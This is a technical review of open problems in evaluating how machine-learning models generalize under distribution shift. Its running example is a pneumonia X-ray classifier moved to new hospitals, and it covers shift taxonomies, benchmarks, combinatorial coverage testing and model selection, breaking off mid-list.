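# Open research directions in evaluating out-of-distribution generalization

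## What an out-of-distribution evaluation must establish

Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation measures how well a machine-learning model works on data that differ systematically from its training data. Developers usually test a model by splitting one dataset at random, training on the larger part and measuring accuracy on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so the score only measures how well the model works on data like its training data. In use, most models are applied to different data, such as data from patients at another hospital, photographs from another camera, or data collected a year later.

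*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of medical imaging systems trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai that developers would like to install in Guangzhou hospitals. Suppose such a system flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Testing it on randomly held-out X-rays from Beijing and Shanghai measures its accuracy for those two cities. A Guangzhou hospital needs to know how accurate the system is on its own X-rays, and for which patients, scanners and wards that accuracy holds.

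### Distributions and the ways they shift

Each X-ray is an input X, and its diagnosis is a label Y. A probability distribution P(X, Y) specifies how likely each combination of X and Y is. A model's training data come from a training distribution, and the data it is tested or used on come from a test distribution. The test data are in-distribution (ID) if the two distributions are the same and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

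An evaluator wants to know the model's expected loss on the test distribution, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the model and ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the f with the lowest average loss on the training examples. With enough data, this works well as long as the training and test distributions match. But ERM does not use the test distribution, so the model it picks can fail badly when the two differ.

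A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X)P(Y|X) and as P(Y)P(X|Y). Most of the common names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example in Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | The relation of labels to inputs | Newer scanners produce sharper images |
| Concept shift | The relation of labels to inputs | Possibly the inputs themselves | Radiologists record pneumonia on fainter evidence |
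| Label shift | How common each label is | How each condition looks on an X-ray | Pneumonia is rarer among the patients |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups already present in training | The data within each group | More bedridden inpatients, fewer outpatients |

When label shift occurs between two hospitals, a model can rank patients correctly at both and still be far off about how many of them are ill. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 34.2% of X-rays showed pneumonia at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.0% in an Indiana hospital network. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common on X-rays with pneumonia as on those without. The shadow would then imply a probability of pneumonia of about 84% at Mount Sinai and about 9% in the Indiana network.

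Real shifts also combine different kinds of change. Zech and colleagues attribute the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai partly to sicker patients and partly to labelling, since their software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility. Sicker patients are a change in population and the labelling difference is concept shift, but the prevalence figure alone cannot separate the two. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also applies "concept shift" to the appearance of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. The hospital equivalent would be a disease absent from training, for which the model should decline to answer.

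A domain is a source or condition of data, such as one hospital, one camera or one image style. *Wilds* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treats all data as a mixture of domains. Either the test domains are new, as in the Guangzhou case, or the training domains appear in different proportions, which is called subpopulation shift. A change in proportions alone can greatly reduce accuracy. If a model is right on 95% of outpatients and 70% of inpatients, its accuracy is 92.5% at a hospital with nine outpatients to every inpatient, and 72.5% at one with the opposite mix.

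Domains can be time periods as well as places. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested one COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution, the second of which extended almost eleven months further into the pandemic. The classifier's area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.76 on the first set to 0.67 on the second. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

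### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Zech and colleagues found a large one in a neural network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the network on new patients from both hospitals and on patients from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH patients and 0.815 on the Indiana patients.

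The pooled AUC overstated how well the model detected pneumonia. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH (34.2% against 1.2%) that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks can easily recognize the hospital. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays, helped by details such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. The pneumonia model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. Indiana's 0.815 is hardly a decline from those scores, as far as AUCs can be compared across different patient populations. Most of the drop from the pooled AUC to Indiana's came from losing the advantage of knowing which hospital a patient came from.

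To test this explanation, they built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and all with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the cases were split evenly, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the first figure rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641. Ranking the five models by internal AUC exactly reverses their ranking by Indiana AUC, so anyone choosing by the standard internal test would have picked the model that scored lowest in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia X-rays, so its figures are imprecise (the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730).

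### Why no model is robust to every shift

No model or training method can handle every distribution shift, partly for a logical reason. If a hospital's records system reversed the code for pneumonia, every gain in accuracy in Beijing and Shanghai would become a loss at that hospital. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) makes the general point that for any training distribution, there is some target distribution on which learning makes predictions worse. Researchers who claim robustness therefore have to name the shifts their claim covers.

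Two reasonable functions can nearly agree on the training range and still differ widely outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with sin(x) and a degree-9 polynomial, which differ by about 1% at most between −π and π but diverge beyond π. Two identical networks learned sin(x) on the inner range, one from x itself and the other from the pair (sin x, cos x), and both had an error of 0.3% there. Between π and 3π, the first had an error of 155.9% and the second 0.3%. The second network succeeded because its inputs already assumed that the pattern repeats. If the polynomial were the correct function, the second network's error would be 99.8%.

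There is a provable limit to what in-distribution testing can reveal. Suppose two candidate rules have a root-mean-square difference of ε on the training range, and each of n observations has noise with standard deviation σ. In the less favourable of the two cases, any test on those observations has at most a Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) chance of identifying the true rule, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If ε is one-fiftieth of σ, the maximum chance is 54% with 100 observations and 84% with 10,000, so more data from the same range does eventually help. Fewer observations can be enough if they come from just outside the range, where the candidates differ more. In the hospital example, "pneumonia is this pattern in the lungs" and "pneumonia is this pattern plus the marks of a portable scanner" may fit the Beijing and Shanghai X-rays about equally well, and a modest labelled sample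 from Guangzhou could distinguish them.

Specialized training methods have the same problem, because each makes its own assumption. Several force the model's internal representation to be statistically independent of the domain. When the domains are hospitals, this constraint removes some of the disease signal if one hospital really has more pneumonia, but it is harmless and probably useful if the hospitals differ only in their scanners. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that no single independence constraint is valid for all kinds of shift. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) uses learning theory to reach a similar condition, that any guarantee needs assumptions connecting the region where data exist to the test region.

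Experiments show that good performance under one distribution shift does not guarantee good performance under another. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found methods that consistently helped with changes in image texture but did nothing for some other shifts, such as a change of geography. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and every model did poorly on at least one of seven OOD test sets. One model scored 86.0% on one set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Even within a single type of shift, one model's advantage over another can disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger, according to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023).

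The question "is this model robust?" therefore has no useful answer, and Yu and colleagues argue that an evaluation should also establish under which types and degrees of shift, and on which inputs, a model works. An average can hide this. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new component for neural networks, includes a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on normal X-rays, of which the model correctly cleared only 59.4%, while it still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases. A hospital that wants a first screen before a radiologist reads every image might accept the many false alarms, but one that wants to shorten the radiologists' queue could not. The pattern may be common, since *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports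 losses of up to 24% in specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%.

### What the evaluator has to work with

How much an evaluation can establish depends on the data at hand, and Yu and colleagues sort the field accordingly.

With labelled test data, the evaluator can do performance testing. For example, radiologists in Guangzhou diagnose a sample of local X-rays and compare their findings with the model's. This is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only the shifts in the sample. It is also expensive for rare conditions, because radiologists must read many X-rays to find a few cases (39 out of 3,807 in Indiana).

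A hospital often has plenty of X-rays but nobody with time to label them. It then needs performance prediction, which means estimating accuracy from unlabelled data. Methods use the model's confidence, the distance between old and new data, or the agreement between separately trained models. Yu and colleagues note that few papers state the shifts under which their method works. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a common set of trained models for comparing the methods. Detecting a change is a separate and easier task. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of chest X-ray classifiers without changing the outputs, and an alarm that monitored those features went off every time. The hospital probably already knows that its X-rays are different, and such an alarm would not show whether the classifier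 had become less accurate.

Before any Guangzhou data exist, the evaluator can only examine properties of the model or its training data. Distributional robustness is the worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Stability is the smallest shift that would push the error past a tolerable level. A hospital may find stability easier to use because it can name an error rate more readily than a distance between distributions. Invariance is the degree to which the learned relation is the same in Beijing as in Shanghai. Flatness, the insensitivity of the loss to small changes in the model's parameters, has the weakest support, because Yu and colleagues cite work that found it associated with worse OOD performance. All of these measures are indirect, and a good value on any of them is a reason to go on to a local test.

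### Directions for research

Yu and colleagues propose three directions that they found largely missing from the literature, and describe a further problem as open.

The first is to find the safe and risky regions for a given model. The Guangzhou hospital could then write a protocol based on them, for instance to use the model on standing X-rays of adult outpatients and to send portable scans straight to a radiologist.

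Another research direction is to evaluate training data. Researchers usually compare architectures or algorithms and hold the data fixed, although no specialized algorithm has brought a large improvement across all kinds of shift. Zech and colleagues instead kept the network and the number of patients fixed across five cohorts and varied the balance of cases between two hospitals, which changed the AUC on the Indiana data by about 0.09. With reliable results of this kind, the hospital or its supplier could decide whether the next thousand X-rays should come from a new city or from underrepresented patients in the cities already covered.

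The remaining proposal is to separate OOD ability from ID ability. Larger networks tend to do better on both kinds of data, and across many models the two accuracies often rise together, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A higher Guangzhou score may therefore reflect general competence rather than a specific ability to transfer. Subtracting one score from the other does not solve this, because a model that scores 95% on ID data and 85% in Guangzhou has a wider gap than one that scores 86% and 84%, but is still the better model for Guangzhou. For a single installation, the hospital can reasonably look at the local score alone. The separation matters more to a supplier who plans to expand to a fourth city and wants to know which model will transfer well.

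The open problem is that a pretrained model's test data may have been in the very large general collections it learned from before anyone trained it on the task, or may closely resemble data that was. A good score in Guangzhou could then mean that the model works on unfamiliar X-rays, or that it was trained on very similar ones. Yu and colleagues describe two partial remedies. Researchers can train everything from scratch, but this is expensive and no longer evaluates the model that a hospital would buy. They can also collect new images, but these stay new only until someone adds them to the next training collection. A hospital is better placed than most researchers to test on new images, since X-rays that have never left its archive are unlikely to be in anyone's pretraining data.

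## Choosing which shifts to test

A hospital's archive reflects only changes that have already happened there. If the Guangzhou hospital plans to buy portable scanners next year, or to extend the pneumonia system from outpatients to intensive care, the archive may contain few examples of either. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which changes to test. Shift coverage is the share of the changes expected in use that an evaluation tests, so computing it requires a list of those changes.

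### From expected changes to tests

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) describes a procedure for making such a list for systems that use cameras. The evaluator starts with a table of factors that could degrade the image, divides each factor into a few discrete states, and notes which factors depend on each other. A grid then enumerates the combinations of states, and the evaluator turns these into robustness requirements for the system. For the pneumonia system, the table might look like this:

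| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Old fixed | New fixed | Old portable | New portable |
| Ward | Outpatient | Emergency | General | Intensive care |
| Age | Under 18 | 18–39 | 40–64 | 65 and over |
| Position | Standing | Sitting | Lying on back | Lying on side |
| Other findings | None | Enlarged heart | Old scarring | Tubes or wires |

Dependencies matter because some combinations hardly ever occur. Few intensive-care patients can stand for an X-ray, so the evaluator should strike out that combination instead of counting it as a gap. However, all five factors in the table describe patients and images, not how radiologists record pneumonia, so tests built from the table would miss concept shift. Radiologists from Shanghai and Guangzhou could check for it by reading the same few hundred X-rays and comparing their diagnoses.

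The evaluator also needs to know how common each level will be in use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest estimating this from real operating data if possible, and otherwise from representative simulations, a physically motivated assumption, or expert judgement, in that order of preference. They distinguish completeness (whether the data include the relevant combinations) from representativeness (whether the data follow the distribution expected in use). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to demonstrate both, but its guidance does not include a method for quantifying either.

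Checking each factor separately does not show that a test set is complete. *Tev* (2026), a method for building environments for AI agents, notes that a collection can be balanced on every factor while the values occur in only a few fixed combinations. For example, half of a hospital's test X-rays might come from portable scanners and half from inpatients, but if these are the same X-rays, the test set includes no outpatient X-rays from portable scanners.

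### Which shifts the common datasets contain

Researchers who compare models or training methods usually take existing datasets instead of building a table like this, and most of those datasets contain mainly one kind of shift. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, measured this. They separate the features that determine the label, such as the pattern in the lungs, from other features z, such as scanner marks. If p is the training distribution and q the test distribution, they define two quantities:

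- Diversity shift: D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz
- Correlation shift: D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

S is the set of features that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T is the set that occurs in both. Diversity shift therefore measures how much is new or has disappeared, and correlation shift measures how much the relationship between shared features and the label has changed. Both range from 0 to 1.

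If 30% of Guangzhou's X-rays come from a scanner absent from the training data, and nothing else differs, D_div is 0.15. For correlation shift, suppose there are two kinds of corner marker, each on half the X-rays in both the training and test data. In training, 90% of X-rays with the first marker and 10% with the second show pneumonia, and in the test data these figures are reversed. Then D_cor is 0.8. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

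To estimate the two quantities on real data, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell whether an example came from the training or the test set. They then estimate how the network's learned features are distributed in each set.

Most of the datasets they measured lie on or near one of the two axes. Diversity shift dominates in PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), OfficeHome (objects in four visual styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals). Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training and the relation flips in the test set. It also dominates in NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and a modified version of CelebA (celebrity faces).

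The choice of dataset changed which training methods looked good. Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialized algorithms with ordinary training (ERM). Three ranked above ERM on the diversity-shift datasets, and two different ones did on the correlation-shift datasets. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every training domain, raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 29.9% to 60.2%, but on PACS it scored 81.1%, against 81.5% for ERM. Ye and colleagues recommend testing on both types of dataset. This seems a sensible minimum, because testers cannot tell that a model relies on a shortcut from a dataset with no correlation shift.

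It is only a minimum because their definitions leave out two of the shifts a hospital might face. They assume the same labelling rule applies in training and testing, which excludes a new diagnostic standard. They also exclude a change in the proportions of groups if every group was already present and the labels within each group have not changed. For example, moving from nine outpatients per inpatient to nine inpatients per outpatient gives a diversity shift of zero.

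Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, use measures that do register these changes. Let L(h₁, h₂) be the average loss of one labelling function when the other supplies the correct answers, and let f_tr and f_te be the true labelling functions in training and testing:

- Covariate shift: M_cov = sup |L_tr(h₁, h₂) − L_te(h₁, h₂)|, over all pairs of functions in a chosen class
- Concept shift: M_cpt = the maximum (or minimum) of L_tr(f_tr, f_te) and L_te(f_tr, f_te)

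If the class contains every function and each error has a loss of 1, covariate shift (M_cov) becomes ½ ∫ |p_tr(x) − p_te(x)| dx. The reversal of inpatients and outpatients then has a covariate shift of 0.8, provided the two groups' X-rays never look the same. Concept shift (M_cpt) becomes the probability that the two labelling rules disagree, measured on either training inputs or test inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, a model's test error is at most its training-domain error plus M_cov plus the smaller of the two M_cpt values.

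Of the nine datasets Zhang and colleagues plot, their own NICO++ has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift. They designed it that way because no algorithm can learn the test labels from training data that contradict them, which is a good reason if the aim is to compare algorithms. An evaluator who wants to know what will happen in Guangzhou needs a benchmark with more concept shift, since one with little cannot show the effect of a different diagnostic standard. The concept-shift estimates also need some caution because Zhang and colleagues approximate each labelling rule with a trained model, so a model's failure on sketches after learning from photographs can be mistaken for a disagreement about labels.

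For language models, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) presents the GenBench taxonomy, which sorts studies along five axes: the motivation, the type of generalization, the type of data shift, the source of the shift, and its locus, meaning the stage of the modelling pipeline where the shift occurs. The types of data shift are covariate shift, label shift and full shift. ("Label shift" here means a change in how labels relate to inputs, called concept shift above.) The locus shows, for instance, whether test text is new relative to the pretraining data or only to the fine-tuning data. An evaluator can use the taxonomy to see which kinds of test are missing from a plan, but it doesn't measure how large a shift is.

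### Collecting, re-splitting and generating data

An evaluator who finds a gap can fill it with data from new places, with a different split of existing data, or with artificial data.

*Wilds* takes the first approach and has three criteria for including a dataset. The shift must substantially lower performance, the split and the metric must reflect a real use, and the training data must come from several labelled domains so that a model has some basis for learning to generalize. In its wildlife dataset, the training photographs come from over 200 cameras and the test photographs from others. The angle, background, vegetation, lighting and mix of animals all change together when the camera changes. This is realistic, but the evaluator cannot vary one factor and hold the rest fixed. *Wilds* also leaves out datasets whose shifts caused no appreciable drop in performance, so it is little help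 in estimating how often shifts do harm.

Re-splitting gives the evaluator more control and needs no new data. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, apply it to models that predict how road users will move. A characterization function c maps each recorded traffic scene to a number or a vector, and a splitting function f uses that value to assign the scene to the seen or the unseen set. Models train only on seen scenes. From about 45,000 scenes in the Waymo driving dataset, Navarro and colleagues built three benchmarks:

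- BackgroundAgents counts the road users that do not affect the vehicle's decisions, and holds out the 15% of scenes with the most.
- EgoSafeShift scores how safety-critical a scene is for the vehicle, and holds out the top 15%.
- Environments converts each road map to a graph, clusters the graphs, and holds out the most distinct clusters.

With a random split, the average error in predicted final position rose by less than 1% from validation to test scenes. It rose by 21% on BackgroundAgents, 13% on Environments and 11% on EgoSafeShift. But of these three, only EgoSafeShift had more frequent predicted collisions, by about 26%, so which shift is most damaging depends on the metric.

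The scenes are real, but some were edited and some are no harder than the rest. For BackgroundAgents, Navarro and colleagues removed the irrelevant road users from the test scenes, so this split is partly a test on edited data. The roads held out in Environments are mostly simple, straight corridors, and a basic model without the map predicted final positions better there than on the training roads.

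More generally, re-splitting can only hold out data that someone has recorded. The BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift test sets share 1% of their combined scenes, whereas two random 15% samples would share about 8%. This implies that only about 0.3% of all scenes are in the top 15% on both scales, so the corpus has few scenes for testing that combination. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their three axes do not cover every possible shift, and adding another requires only a new pair of functions.

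Other researchers make the split as difficult as possible. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, used an evolutionary search to remove connected regions from the interior of 40 tabular datasets, then tested models on those regions. Their model, a sum of smooth curves, lost less accuracy than a widely used tree-based one. They say they studied only diversity shift, so the advantage may not extend to shortcuts.

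Generated data allow the most control. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre et al., 2025) redraws images from 12 datasets of 20 classes each in 20 visual styles, which gives 4,800 combinations of class and style. Waterbirds, a popular benchmark for shortcuts, has only four groups, made from two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. With *Stylized Meta-Album*, an evaluator can make any style common for one class and rare for another, and choose how strong the resulting shortcut is. Mussard and colleagues found that using more diverse groups changed the ranking of training algorithms, which suggests that some published rankings depend on having very few groups.

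This approach does not tie the shift to a real cause. Style transfer changes colour and texture across the whole image, as a new stain or sensor may do, but nobody knows whether a model that performs well on painted styles will also do so on images from a new scanner. Mussard and colleagues write that natural variation would be preferable if researchers could control it. *Wilds* cites cases where robustness to synthetic changes did not carry over to natural ones, including a method that improved results on a standard vision dataset but consistently worsened them on satellite images.

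Whichever approach they choose, benchmark designers can at least state what their benchmarks cover. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) present MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They list six datasets, three kinds of task, six combinations of inputs and 95 pairings of training and test domains. The list shows, for example, that the fault diagnosis results come from one motor dataset with four operating conditions. They also test corrupted and missing inputs in the new domains, so models face these problems and the change of domain together.

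The breadth of MMDG-Bench affected its conclusions. A method called MBCD had the best average on kitchen videos with sound, at 64.9% against 59.8% for ERM. On motor faults it came last, at 69.1% against 69.9%. A benchmark with only kitchen videos would have made MBCD look like a clear improvement.

### Covering combinations of factors

The five factors in the hospital's table, with four levels each, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Estimating accuracy on each from 100 X-rays would take 102,400 labelled images. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, needs fewer combinations because it requires only that every pair of levels from two different factors occur together in at least one test. The 10 pairs of factors have 16 pairs of levels each, or 160 in total. Each test covers 10 of these, so at least 16 tests are needed, and 16 are enough if chosen well.

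The table below gives such a set, called a covering array. Each cell is one test, and its three digits are the levels of age, position and other findings.

| | Outpatient | Emergency | General | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old fixed scanner | 1-1-1 | 2-3-4 | 3-4-2 | 4-2-3 |
| New fixed scanner | 2-2-2 | 1-4-3 | 4-3-1 | 3-1-4 |
| Old portable scanner | 3-3-3 | 4-1-2 | 1-2-4 | 2-4-1 |
| New portable scanner | 4-4-4 | 3-2-1 | 2-1-3 | 1-3-2 |

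With 100 X-rays per cell, the hospital would need 1,600 labelled images. At an accuracy of 80%, each cell's estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 points. One cell (new fixed scanner, intensive care, 3-1-4) would require X-rays of standing patients in intensive care. The evaluator would have to replace that cell and perhaps add a test or two to recover the other pairs it covered.

However, 16 tests with 10 triples each can cover at most 160 of the 640 possible triples of levels. Covering all of them takes 64 tests. For example, the only intensive-care patients tested on an old portable scanner are aged 18–39. The model could plausibly fail only on patients over 65 in that situation, and these tests would not show it. A poor result in one cell is also hard to interpret, because none of the cell's 10 pairs occurs in any other cell.

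A covering array is also a poor guide to average accuracy, because it includes all levels about equally often, while some levels are more common than others in use. Stefani and colleagues measure such mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the expected distribution and Q is the distribution in the test data. If 90% of patients are outpatients but only half of the test X-rays come from outpatients, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms), which they label "poor". *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports a related effect. An object detector's test images resembled the training data less as the selection moved from pairs to triples to sets of four.

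The remedy is to report accuracy for each group and weight the groups by expected use. In the earlier example of a hospital with nine outpatients to every inpatient, a test split evenly between the two groups would give an accuracy of 82.5%, and weighting would correct this to 92.5%.

### Whether combinatorial coverage finds failures

The case for testing shifts in pairs comes from software testing. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites evidence that most software faults are caused by interactions among two to four components. A learned model may not follow this pattern, since it has no separate components that correspond to age or scanner type.

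Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, adapted the method to compare datasets. Ordinary t-way coverage is the share of all valid combinations of t levels that appear in a dataset. Their set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. For a test set and a training set, it is |D_test \ D_train| / |D_test|, where D_test and D_train are the sets of combinations that appear in each.

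In one experiment, a network trained on upright handwritten digits was tested on rotated ones. Each image had four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average darkness, and its region in another network's map of the images. An image counted as covered if each of the six pairs of its factor levels occurred together in some training image. At a rotation of 15 degrees, accuracy was 96% on covered images and 81% on the rest. At 45 degrees, it was 49% on covered images and 18% on the rest.

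So the measure picked out harder images, but the network still got many covered images wrong. At 45 degrees, it misclassified half of the covered images, which made up 83% of the total. The share of test combinations missing from training also stayed between 5% and 10% for every rotation, while accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90. The reverse measure, the share of training combinations missing from the test data, did rise as accuracy fell. An evaluator would need labels to repeat the calculation, because the digit itself was one of the factors.

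Cody and Freeman looked for the same relation in six small tabular datasets and found a difference in coverage between correctly and incorrectly classified examples in nearly every case. First transforming the data to move the classes further apart enlarged the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, but reduced it in all three comparisons on a dataset of rice grains. These results are weak support for coverage under distribution shift, because they split each dataset at random and the test data were therefore in-distribution. They also used all the data, including the test labels, to learn the transformations.

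Measuring coverage inside the model has had less success. Several methods count how many neurons, or combinations of neurons, a test set activates. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, note that research has found little correlation between these counts and the quality of a test set.

*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of pairwise coverage. Wan and Wang studied models that answer questions about images. They altered the image in five ways (such as blur) and the question in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths, giving 400 joint conditions for each of 1,500 questions. They ran all of them on four models, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

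Testing each change separately missed many failures. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under all 40 single changes, the models got 26–29% wrong under at least one joint condition. About 90% of these failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, so most were not random. A single user would see failures much less often than the 26–29% figure suggests, however, because fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests failed.

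Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests out of the 400. Pairwise covering arrays found 53–57% of the affected questions. Testing every combination at maximum strength found 65–68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures on other images found about 80%. Covering arrays probably found fewer because they spread their tests across all strengths, so only a few of the 25 have both changes at their strongest. However, 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 maximum-strength tests failed at least one of the other joint tests.

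Pairwise coverage seems more useful for checking a test plan for obvious gaps than for finding the most failures on a fixed budget. An evaluator who already has results from similar models should spend most of the budget on the shifts where those models failed.

### Factors missing from the list

A coverage score measures how much of a list of factors a test set covers, but the list may omit the change that matters. In 2019, few hospitals would have listed a new respiratory disease as a factor, so a test set could have covered every pair and triple of listed factors and still missed it.

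One reply is to let a network find the factors. The rotated digits offer some support, because coverage still tracked accuracy even though none of the four factors was rotation. The relation depended on one factor, the region in the learned map, and disappeared when Cody and colleagues removed it. However, they used the rotated images when drawing the region boundaries, so they already had examples of the unlisted change. A related method, Input Distribution Coverage, divides up a representation learned from the training inputs. According to *TEASMA* (2023), it can only measure coverage on in-distribution inputs, so it cannot help with a change that produces a new kind of image.

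Another reply is to collect data from many real places. A new hospital differs from the old ones in ways that nobody has listed, and the test includes all of them. This is the best argument for natural datasets despite their lack of control. However, this approach covers only factors that already vary between the places sampled, so data from hospitals in 2019 would not have helped test for the changes COVID-19 caused.

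The tests may also carry over to an unforeseen change that closely resembles a listed one. Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 44 image classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026). They ranked correctly classified images by the probability a classifier assigned to the right answer after synthetic corruption, then photographed the images again from a screen or a print. The 20% of images with the lowest probability contained 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% on prints. But ranking by the classifier's confidence in the original images found 58% and 36%, so the synthetic tests added only about nine percentage points.

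These replies reduce the problem but don't solve it. An evaluator should publish the list of factors with the coverage score and reserve some of the budget for data chosen without using the list, such as a random sample of recent X-rays.

### What a coverage measure would have to predict

High coverage should predict fewer failures in use that no test revealed, although testing a combination does not make a model any better at it. Wan and Wang's definitions can be adapted to measure such failures. Discovery is the share of affected cases that the chosen tests find, and residual failure is the share of accepted cases that fail outside those tests, which in their study means in the rest of the 400 conditions. A hospital would have to count failures recorded after installation instead, including those caused by factors that were not on the list.

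Suppose 20 hospitals each fix a table of factors, test the same pneumonia system, and record the coverage of their tests before installing it. Over the next year, radiologists check a random sample of the system's results at every hospital. If coverage is a useful measure, hospitals with higher coverage should find fewer errors in situations where their tests had led them to expect good performance. This should also hold among hospitals that labelled the same number of X-rays, since larger test sets tend both to cover more combinations and to give more precise estimates.

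The measure would also have to choose tests better than simpler methods do, such as taking the most extreme cases or those on which the model is least confident. Wan and Wang's results suggest that taking the most extreme cases is a strong alternative. If failures were as surprising at hospitals with high coverage as at those with low coverage, the score would describe the test set but would not be a reason to trust the model.

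## Keeping test data out of training and model selection

Even a well-chosen set of shifts is a fair test only if developers have not used the test data to train or choose the model. Suppose the supplier of the pneumonia system trains 20 versions, tests them all on 200 labelled X-rays from Guangzhou, and reports the best score. If every version is really 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average. Real versions share many of their errors, so the overestimate would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

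Test information can also leak in through pretraining. Even if the supplier never looked at the test set, the model's pretraining data may have included X-rays from Guangzhou.

The hospital can use half of the X-rays to choose one of the 20 versions and the other half to measure its accuracy. But that score applies only to Guangzhou. A supplier who wants to sell the system in a city with no labelled X-rays has to choose a version without using any data from that city.

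### Choosing a model without the test domain

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training. They normally try several settings and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set from the same source as the test set. In domain generalization, where a model learns from several domains and must work in a new one, no such validation set exists.

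Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied how much this matters. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and nine training algorithms, including ordinary training (ERM). They held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. They also repeated the whole search three times, so that a lucky draw would not look like a better algorithm. In total they trained 45,900 networks and compared three ways of choosing among them:

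- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled data. This makes sense if the new domain is similar to the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains with each training domain held out in turn, picks the settings with the best average on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them. It treats the training and test domains as draws from one population of domains.
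- Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, and they limited it to one look per setting.

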